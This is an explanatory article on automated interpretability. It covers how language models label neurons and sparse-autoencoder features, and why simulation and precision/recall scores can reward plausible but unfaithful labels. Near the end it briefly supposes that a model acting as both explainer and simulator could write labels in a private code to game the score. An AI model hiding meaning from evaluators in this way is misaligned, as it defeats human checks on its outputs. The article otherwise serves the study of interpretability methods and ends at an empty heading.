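# Plausible but unfaithful natural-language labels for neurons and learned features

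## Neurons, learned features and what a label claims about them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in a short phrase, what a small part of another language model does. The part may be a neuron in the model itself or a learned feature, which a second, smaller network extracts from the model. Either one is a *unit*, and the phrase describing it, such as "days of the week", is its *label*. Researchers now have labels for hundreds of thousands of neurons and millions of features. Many of these labels seem to fit a few examples but fail to predict which new texts will activate the unit, or how changing the unit will affect the model's output.

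### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately.

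The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies the numbers in the incoming vector x by its own weights w, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function g:

a = g(w·x + b)

The number a is the neuron's *activation* on that token. A common choice of g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by a, to the token's running vector, which later layers read. So a neuron has a reading side, the weights that decide when it activates, and a writing side, the vector it adds. Newer models use a somewhat more complicated formula in which strongly negative activations also matter, but their neurons still have both sides. A neuron "fires" on a text if its activation rises above zero, or above a chosen threshold, on at least one token.

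One reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them is that the function g acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this encourages training to align meaningful properties of the input with individual neurons. Training may still not produce that alignment.

### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as curves in an image. Others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. The most famous case, which Cammarata retells in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a search that found neurons responding to compound terms such as "social security", where the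 two words together mean something different from the words apart. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. They possibly fired more strongly on some of these than on the original term, so a label based only on the first search would have been badly wrong.

The leading explanation for why a neuron responds to more than one property is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to represent five properties of its input in two dimensions. When all the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes errors only when several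 properties occur together, which seldom happens when they are rare, so the benefit of representing more properties outweighs the errors. If a layer represents far more properties than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

Polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two properties are each represented by their own neuron, rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, yet the two neurons still have room for both properties and no information is lost. According to their survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

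Researchers now also disagree about how common the problem is. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations as separate cases. The figure depends on where one draws the line between weak and strong activations and on what counts as a single job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Neither result helps much with a label that describes a neuron's main job but omits its others.

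### Learned features

If neurons mix things together, one response is to look for better units. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that takes a vector x from inside the model and rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes the activations of all the dictionary's entries at once:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector from them:

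x′ = Df + c

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each number in f is the activation of one *feature*, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. Like a neuron, a feature has a reading side and a writing side, so a label can be wrong about it in the same ways.

Training pushes the SAE to make x′ close to x while keeping most of f at zero. A common version minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. Some variants instead keep only the largest few activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) labelled features from SAEs with dictionaries of up to 131,000 features. Fewer than 60 of these were active on any one token.

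Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure inside the model. Features often look cleaner than neurons, which is why the method caught on, but training produces them as numbered columns without labels, so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

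### Why the labels are automatic

People used to label neurons by hand, reading the texts that activated each one and writing down what those texts had in common. In 2023 OpenAI instead had GPT-4 write a label for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and grade each label by predicting activations from it. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. At one minute per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about two and a half years to label them all.

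Labelling a dictionary's features by hand would take even longer. A small dictionary has 16,384 features, and researchers need a separate one for each place in a model they want to study. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for two of its Gemma models, with over 30 million features in total. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a single dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Labelling those at a minute each would take about 133 years of work. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features with a language model costs $200.

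Labels are easy to produce but hard to check. OpenAI's stated goal is to interpret its largest models to detect alignment and safety problems. Other proposed uses include finding biases and editing what a model knows. All of these uses depend on labels being right about units that no human has looked at.

### Two claims in one phrase

The label "days of the week" has no verb, so it doesn't specify how the unit relates to days of the week, and a reader might interpret it in at least two ways.

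The *input claim* is about what makes the unit fire. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, state it strictly: the unit activates on all the texts that fit the label and on no others. To test this, a tester first has to decide which texts fit. The string "2001" fits the label "years between 2000 and 2003", and in principle so does "the year before 2002", but in practice testers settle for a finite list.

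The *output claim* is about how the unit affects the text the model goes on to produce. Checking it takes an *intervention*, which means setting the unit's activation to a chosen value while the model runs and observing what changes. The claim has more than one version. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ask whether turning the unit up makes the model write about the thing the label names. Huang and colleagues ask whether the model relies on the unit to carry that thing from input to answer. For example, if a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the model's answer.

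What activates a feature can be completely different from the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that pushes the model towards the concept of war. Neither description is good alone, but together they make sense, since the feature seems to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". In a simpler example from OpenAI, a neuron that activates on full stops might be making the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences, and you can't tell which from its activations alone.

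*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a third example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. Its automatic label, written to describe when the neuron activates, doesn't mention that effect.

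Most automatic labels are based on texts that activate the unit, so the evidence behind them is about what activates it. But people also use these labels to choose which features to turn up or down, and for that the label must be right about how the feature affects the model's output.

### Plausible and faithful

A label is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, who usually sees a few examples alongside it. It is *faithful* if it is true of what the unit does, over the inputs or effects it claims to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for explanations of a model's decisions, where plausibility means how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness means how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction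 that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. This applies quite strongly to unit labels. A reader who sees the label "days of the week" next to three sentences about Wednesday will approve of it, without knowing whether the unit also responds to Thursday.

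Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. Any short explanation leaves something out, so someone can always find a counterexample. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, and there is a standard way to do this for the input claim.

### Precision, recall and F1

A label's *precision* is the share of inputs matching the label that activate the unit. Its *recall* is the share of activating inputs that match the label. Huang and colleagues used both measures to audit OpenAI's labels and found that even the top-scoring labels did badly on new inputs. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and on a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

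Suppose a tester runs a unit with this label on ten sentences, seven that contain a day of the week and three that don't.

| Word in the sentence | Label predicts | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday | fires | fires | 4 hits |
| Thursday, Saturday, Sunday | fires | silent | 3 false predictions |
| Philadelphia | silent | fires | 1 omission |
| pizza, violin | silent | silent | 2 correct silences |

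The label predicts seven activations and gets four, so precision is 4/7, or 0.57. The unit fires five times and the label accounts for four of them, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

The harmonic mean is low whenever precision or recall is low. If the label were "the word Wednesday", precision would be 1.0 and recall 0.2. Their ordinary average is 0.6, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.33.

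In detectors and medical tests, the device's output is the prediction, but here the label is the prediction and the unit's behaviour is the truth. If an engineer used this unit as an alarm for days of the week, the three false predictions in the table would be days that the alarm missed, and Philadelphia would be the false alarm. Low precision therefore means that the unit misses inputs the label describes, and low recall means that it fires on inputs the label doesn't describe.

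The scores also depend heavily on the choice of test sentences. On the ten sentences above, the useless label "any text at all" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.0, which gives it an F1 of 0.67, the same as "days of the week". Suppose we add 990 sentences that contain no day of the week and don't activate the unit. The F1 of "days of the week" stays the same, because precision and recall don't count sentences where the label correctly predicts no activation, but the precision of "any text at all" drops to 0.005. The larger test is more realistic, since Paulo and colleagues note that activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. Plain accuracy doesn't help when activations are rare, because the label "nothing activates this unit" would be correct on 99.5% of the thousand sentences.

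Recall is also limited because it counts only activations on sentences the tester chose to include. If the tester adds sentences about Boston, Chicago and Denver to the table, and the unit fires on all three, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the original ten sentences had left out Philadelphia, recall would have been 1.0 before these additions.

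## How a language model writes a label

A language model writes the label from a small set of example texts, so the choice of texts matters even before the label is tested. Researchers run a large body of text through the model they are studying and record how strongly each unit activates on every token. For each unit, they pick some texts that activate it, mark the tokens where it activates, and ask a second language model, the *explainer*, what the texts have in common. They use its answer as the label. The explainer usually gets no other information about the unit, though some pipelines add a list of the tokens the unit makes more likely.

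### From ten million tokens to forty examples

The corpus determines which features can get a label. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training dataset, through models such as Gemma 2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens. In the Gemma SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of features per layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% never fired. A dataset closer to the SAEs' training data reduced the figure to 1%, even with 256-token pieces.

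For each feature, Paulo and colleagues then chose 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each. They put double angle brackets around the activating tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the passage. The prompt began with worked examples. In one, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer described common idioms that convey positive sentiment. The 40 real passages followed, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the label. Since 32 tokens is only about two dozen words, the model couldn't detect patterns that depend on text outside that span, and Paulo and colleagues expect poor labels for features that respond to longer stretches of text.

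Their $200 per million features is a fiftieth of a cent per label. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, gave a similar figure in July 2024, $160 per million labels with GPT-4o mini, but $3,400 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the labels by asking Llama whether each of 100 passages fits costs $588 per 100,000 features. That is about 29 times the cost of writing them, so a project may be able to afford labels for every feature but not thorough tests of those labels.

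### Strong activations or the whole range

OpenAI built its 2023 labels from the text excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five with the highest activation on any single token. Many researchers still use this method, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten texts with the strongest activations as the standard choice.

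The strongest activations can be a very small part of what a unit does. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand will produce 10,000 activations in 10 million tokens. The top 40 are 0.4% of these, and the rest may look different. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image model whose strongest activations come from snow and whose weaker ones come from dogs. Earlier methods labelled only the snow. Even a perfect explainer will leave out the dogs if it sees only the top 40 activations and none of them come from dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports something similar in GPT-2, where most polysemantic neurons respond to different concepts at different typical strengths, with limited overlap.

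Examples drawn at random from all of a feature's activations can include weaker ones. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of the activations, a random sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including it at least once. If it accounts for 1%, the chance is 33%. Even when the second meaning is included, one or two examples of it out of 40 may not affect the label.

Paulo and colleagues compared these choices on more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength, and on 100 passages that didn't activate it. Another language model used the label to judge which passages activate the feature (detection) or which have the right tokens marked (fuzzing). In a cheaper test, embedding, a small model measured how similar each passage was to the label. These are the median scores, where 0.5 is about what guessing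 would give:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread evenly over the range of strengths | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences between the sampling methods are small, and labels written from the strongest examples even score best on the embedding test. Accuracy drops from the strongest tenth of activations to the weakest for every kind of label, but it drops faster for labels written from the strongest examples. Those labels are, however, better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature. EleutherAI also found lower accuracy on weak activations in its tests on GPT-2, and suggests that weak activations are less closely related to what the feature mainly represents. If so, part of the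 decline would remain however the explainer's examples were chosen.

The choice of examples can matter a great deal for a single feature. One of Paulo and colleagues' features fires on the word "buffer", on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. Given the strongest examples, the explainer described only the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote a clumsier label that included buff and Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a label about meals, eating and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The whole range apparently made the pattern harder to find, and the explainer wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54.

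Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, labelled the features of a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They showed the explainer examples from the strongest tenth of activations and an equal number that didn't activate the feature. They found this worked better than sampling every level of activation, but they tested the labels on the strongest fifth of activations. As Paulo and colleagues point out, such a test can't reveal the main weakness of labels written from strong examples, which is that they may not fit weaker activations.

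Some recent pipelines mix examples of different activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sample from several bands of activation strength and add documents that don't activate the feature. But they use only ten documents per label, so each band gets very few.

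### The same unit in different datasets

A sample covers only the corpus it came from, however evenly it is drawn. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can mislead, two years before OpenAI automated the labelling. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

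Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what songs mean. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they showed people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these sets would have had grounds to label the neuron confidently, but the other two sets would have contradicted the label.

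Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. For randomly chosen neurons, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The annotators also agreed on a pattern for 82% of the random directions they examined in BERT's vector space, though there is no particular reason to expect such directions to mean anything. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents that theme.

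Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. BERT also places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so tend to share a topic whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. The annotators also contributed, since at least one of the two saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

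Their "neurons" were coordinates of a single vector that summarises a whole sentence at BERT's final layer. MLP neurons and SAE features are quite different, so the figures may not apply to them, but the basic problem could. A more varied corpus should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses one for this reason, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

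Experiments by van der Ben and colleagues suggest that sampling remains a problem for SAE features. They relabelled the same features using four corpora, and also using five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly. The wording of the labels stayed similar by two automatic measures, but their scores varied widely. On most tests, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Some of this variation is probably noise in the scoring, since the detection test used only about 20 texts per label. Still, getting a similar label twice doesn't show that the label is good.

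### What better prompts change

OpenAI's original prompt put each token on its own line, followed by its activation. Lee and colleagues found this format hard for a person to read and wasteful, since it takes four times as many tokens as the text itself. They tried four layouts that read more naturally. The best overall, Summary, shows the plain excerpt and then lists its most strongly activating tokens. It cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

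With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the labels also improved. On randomly chosen neurons, the average simulation score, which is the correlation between the real activations and those a model predicts from the label, rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers rated labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, there was no statistically significant difference in simulation scores (0.121 and 0.124) or ratings (4.37 and 4.40).

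The gains from other improvements to the explainer also level off. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 for labels by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for labels by the 70B model, and 0.75 for labels by either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 examples did no better than 40. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made almost no difference. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, step-by-step reasoning made the labels vaguer because it focused on irrelevant details. All of these changes leave the explainer with the same kind of evidence about the unit.

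### Why the label reads well either way

The explainer looks for a common pattern because the prompt instructs it to. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to describe what the examples share, to be concise and not to list alternative interpretations, and say it needn't mention uninformative examples. These instructions are reasonable ways to get a tidy label, but they leave little room for an answer like "half of these are about food and the rest have nothing in common". The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues used does include an instruction to admit when a pattern is unclear, but it also includes one to focus on the pattern across all the examples.

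Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels and activation data, displays the reasoning that some explainers write before answering. One explainer wrote that the top texts were diverse: medical research, a question about a zip archive, a shooting event and a person's name. It then suggested that the unit links short tokens to the ones that follow, such as "Sho" and "oting", a description that fits almost any text. Rules about format can also influence a label's content. Another explainer was choosing between "Celtic languages" and "Celtic languages and culture", which adds a claim about culture. It wrote that two words might be too short for a rule requiring at least three.

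A more basic problem is the lack of counterexamples. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that receives only activating passages could reasonably answer "the word stop", because no passage shows that the feature is inactive on "stop the car". Adding random inactive passages seldom helps, since they are unlikely to contain "stop". The explainer needs inactive passages that closely resemble the activating ones, and some newer methods search for these and use them to revise the label.

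The explainer produces a label even without such evidence. Bouzid and colleagues obtained labels for 99.5% of their 16,384 features, all except those with too few examples. When they tested the labels, 46% had an F1 below 0.5, which they treat as chance level, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. The model being described takes both text and X-ray images as input, but the explainer received only text, so it could not detect patterns in the images. Many of the low-scoring features received stock phrases about radiology. Seventeen of them had the same label, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which is fluent and describes a routine part of a radiologist's work.

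Comparing several explainers can expose some bad labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects labels from three explainers for each feature and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, but warns that explainers may agree because they share the same biases. Disagreement is easier to interpret. On their project page, Lee and colleagues show the labels GPT-4 wrote for one neuron under their five prompts, including "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions", "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement" and conversational idioms. These can't all be good descriptions of the same neuron, but their wording doesn't show which to reject.

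Human raters don't reliably catch unfaithful labels. For neurons that OpenAI had scored as relatively interpretable, raters gave GPT-4's labels an average of 4.27 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on the prompt. For neurons chosen by the same rule, the average simulation score was between 0.22 and 0.23, where 1 would mean that the simulator predicted activations perfectly from the labels. Some of the gap is probably because the simulator, a version of GPT-3.5, was weaker than GPT-4.

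## Scoring a label by simulating activations

People often approve of labels that predict very little, so a useful test can't rely on anyone's opinion of the label. OpenAI published such a test in May 2023, alongside its labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. A language model, the *simulator*, reads the label but not the examples used to write it, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of new texts. The better the predictions track the real activations, the higher the label's score. William Saunders, a member of the team, came up with the method.

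### Predicting every token

OpenAI used GPT-4 as the simulator. The prompt says that each neuron responds to some particular thing in a short document and that most activations will be 0. It then gives worked examples from other neurons, followed by the label and the text. For each token, the simulator predicts a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's strongest activation.

OpenAI averages all the possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the simulator gives it, instead of taking the most likely number. If the simulator gives a 10% chance to 0, a 70% chance to 1 and a 20% chance to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

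The slow way to get these probabilities is to write a separate prompt for each token, ending the text at that token, and have the model predict its activation. Ten excerpts of 64 tokens then take 640 prompts per label, or about 197 million for all 307,200 neurons. The fast way puts a whole excerpt in one prompt, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next at every position in its prompt, so OpenAI can read off the probability of each activation from 0 to 10 just before each "unknown" in one pass. This takes ten prompts per label, or about 3 million in total. Both methods predict a token's activation only from the text up to that token, which is fair because GPT-2 XL's neurons can't respond to later text either.

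The fast way works only if the company running the simulator provides the probabilities. OpenAI's public interface didn't provide them for GPT-4 in 2023, so Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's code has a fallback in which the simulator copies out the text and writes a number after each token. If it makes a copying mistake, the code sets every prediction for that text to zero, so a good label can score badly because of copying errors.

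Simulation is expensive compared with other tests. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features on five examples each with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. Part of the price gap may come from EleutherAI's labelling library, *sae auto interp*, whose simulation code doesn't use the fast readout, according to its documentation.

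### Turning predictions into a score

OpenAI pools the tokens from all the test texts and computes a single Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (n σₐ σₛ)

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i and sᵢ is the predicted one. Their averages over all n tokens are ā and s̄, and their standard deviations are σₐ and σₛ. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The formula cancels out differences in scale, so the simulator can use a scale from 0 to 10 even though the neuron's activations have their own units. This is convenient because a label like "days of the week" gives no units.

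Suppose we test the unit that fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" on the sentence "The market opens on Wednesday and closes Thursday", with each word as one token. The simulator predicts 9 for both days and 0 for the other six words, but the unit's activation is 2.1 on "Wednesday" and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.65. Adding hundreds of tokens on which the simulator correctly predicts 0 raises it only to 0.71.

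The figure 0.71 is the square root of one half. When a unit is either on or off, the simulator's predictions are too, and both are off on most tokens, the formula comes out close to

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

with both quantities counted over tokens. Here the precision is 0.5, because one of the two predicted activations happened, and the recall is 1. So the formula itself penalises false predictions and omissions about equally, and gives little credit for the easy silent tokens. How well the score detects a bad label then depends largely on which texts go into the test.

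### Five strong texts and five random ones

OpenAI's main score used ten texts per neuron. According to Huang and colleagues, five contained some of the neuron's strongest activations and five were drawn at random from the corpus. The explainer hadn't seen the five texts with strong activations.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method, why using only random texts, though simpler, works badly. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample contains few activations to predict. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand and its activations are spread evenly, there is a 73% chance that it doesn't fire on any of the 320 tokens in five random excerpts. Polysemantic neurons are a further difficulty because there may be no simple label that fits all their activations. OpenAI also reported scores on random texts, which were lower than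 those on the mixed sets.

Mixing strongly activating texts with random ones ensures that there is something to predict, but it guarantees only that the test includes the neuron's strongest activations. Weaker activations are included only if they happen to occur in the random texts or elsewhere in the strongly activating ones. The label "snow" can therefore score very well for a neuron that also responds, more weakly, to dogs. The test may also reward a label that helps the simulator distinguish the strongly activating texts from the random ones, even if it doesn't help the simulator find the right tokens within them.

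### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI interpreted a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than accounting for most of its behaviour. OpenAI also said that most of these well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly.

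A low score could come from the explainer, the simulator or the neuron, and there was evidence for each cause. Human labels scored better than GPT-4's, so the explainer had room to improve. Larger simulators made better predictions but, according to Atkinson and Feucht, still hadn't reached human performance. Scores were also lower for neurons in later layers, and much lower when OpenAI labelled neurons in larger models.

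The evidence against the neurons came from OpenAI's search for better units. OpenAI started with a random direction in the model's activations, had GPT-4 label it, and recorded the simulator's predictions. It then kept those predictions fixed while adjusting the direction so that its activations correlated better with them, wrote a new label, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. This suggests that neurons were a poor choice of unit, but the procedure optimised the score directly, so it would also have favoured directions that scored well because of gaps in what the score measures.

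These results are for GPT-4 and a 2019 model, and OpenAI found that better explainers raised the average score. Its warning that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test has lasted better. OpenAI gave this warning because the labels describe a correlation between texts and activations without explaining the mechanism that produces the activations. It also tried a score based on the neuron's effects on the rest of the model, but that was expensive, and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute.

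### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

A high-scoring label can fail even on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues show this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". On equal numbers of sentences with each year, half of the label's predictions are wrong, so its precision is 0.50.

Now consider the simulation test. The five strong texts all contain "2000", since nothing else activates the neuron. The simulator predicts high activations there and is right. It would also predict a high activation on "2001", which would be wrong, but only if "2001" appears. If a fraction p of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

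1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the random texts contain nothing that could expose the mistake, so the predictions match the activations on every token and the label scores 1.0.

The argument leaves out the possibility that the strong texts also contain "2001". A text that mentions one year is more likely than a random text to mention the next. If 5% of excerpts containing "2000" also contain "2001", at least one of the five strong texts will expose the mistake 23% of the time, and the label will still get a perfect score about three times in four.

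A single excerpt that exposes a label's error also lowers its score only a little. The table below gives the correlation for ten excerpts of 64 tokens, assuming that the neuron is either on or off and that the simulator follows the label exactly.

| Neuron fires on | Label | Years in the ten texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2000 and 2001 | 2000 five times | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 2000 and 2001 | 2000 five times, 2001 once | 0.91 |
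| 2000 | 2000 and 2001 | 2000 five times, 2001 five times | 0.70 |
| 2000 and 2001 | 2000 | 2000 three times, 2001 twice | 0.77 |

When the sample includes one mistake, the label still scores 0.91, well within the range of OpenAI's best. The score drops below 0.8 only when "2001" appears several times, which almost never happens with random sampling. A better simulator wouldn't help, because the scores in the table already assume a perfect one.

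### Why broad labels get through

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow. This mistake lowers the score more, because the strongly activating texts include both years and so reveal the omission. Texts that fit a label but don't activate the neuron would show that the label is too broad, but the procedure doesn't search for them.

OpenAI's author notes credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the labels were overly broad. EleutherAI describes the same problem with its own "don't stop" feature. Given the label "the word stop", a simulator could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. EleutherAI concludes that simulation is biased towards recall. This is true of the method as OpenAI ran it, but the bias comes from how the test sentences were sampled. The correlation would drop if the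 test included enough sentences like "the bus stop is closed".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" covers everything that activates the neuron, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is 0.5 because it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. If we replaced those three with random pictures of chairs and bridges, "animal" would score the same as "pet". In the paper's control tests, correlation on complete data could tell a correct label from one that was too broad or too narrow, but scoring on a mixture of top and random examples could not.

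Labels with high scores can also miss many activations. When Huang and colleagues audited labels that scored at least 0.8, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of the activations on average. A bias towards broad labels can't explain these misses. One likely reason for them is that the audit counted any activation above zero, while the simulation test focused on the strongest.

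### What simulation can measure

Despite these problems, simulation is a more demanding test of a label than most because it measures how well the label predicts the strength of each activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "furious" and 3 on "annoyed", and the two words are equally common. A simulator given the label "words for anger" might predict 8 for both, which would give a correlation of about 0.88. With the label "words for anger, especially intense anger", the correlation could be closer to 1. A test that only checks whether each text activates the neuron would score the two labels the same.

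Simulation scoring also tests whether a label gets the position of the activation right. If a neuron fires on the word after "buffer", a label that says "the word buffer" will lead the simulator to mark the wrong token every time, and the correlation will be about zero. A test of whole passages would miss this error. The label still contains a real clue to what the neuron does, but anyone who wants to know exactly when the neuron fires needs the position to be right.

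Simulation is also convenient because the texts come straight from a corpus, so nobody has to decide in advance which strings fit the label or write sentences containing them. However, the simulator may interpret a vague label differently from a human reader. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* therefore recommends using different models as explainer and simulator. If the same model does both jobs, it could misunderstand a concept in the same way twice, or even write labels in a code that only it can read, and still get a high score. OpenAI checked for the second possibility by asking people to compare labels, and people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

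### Using more texts

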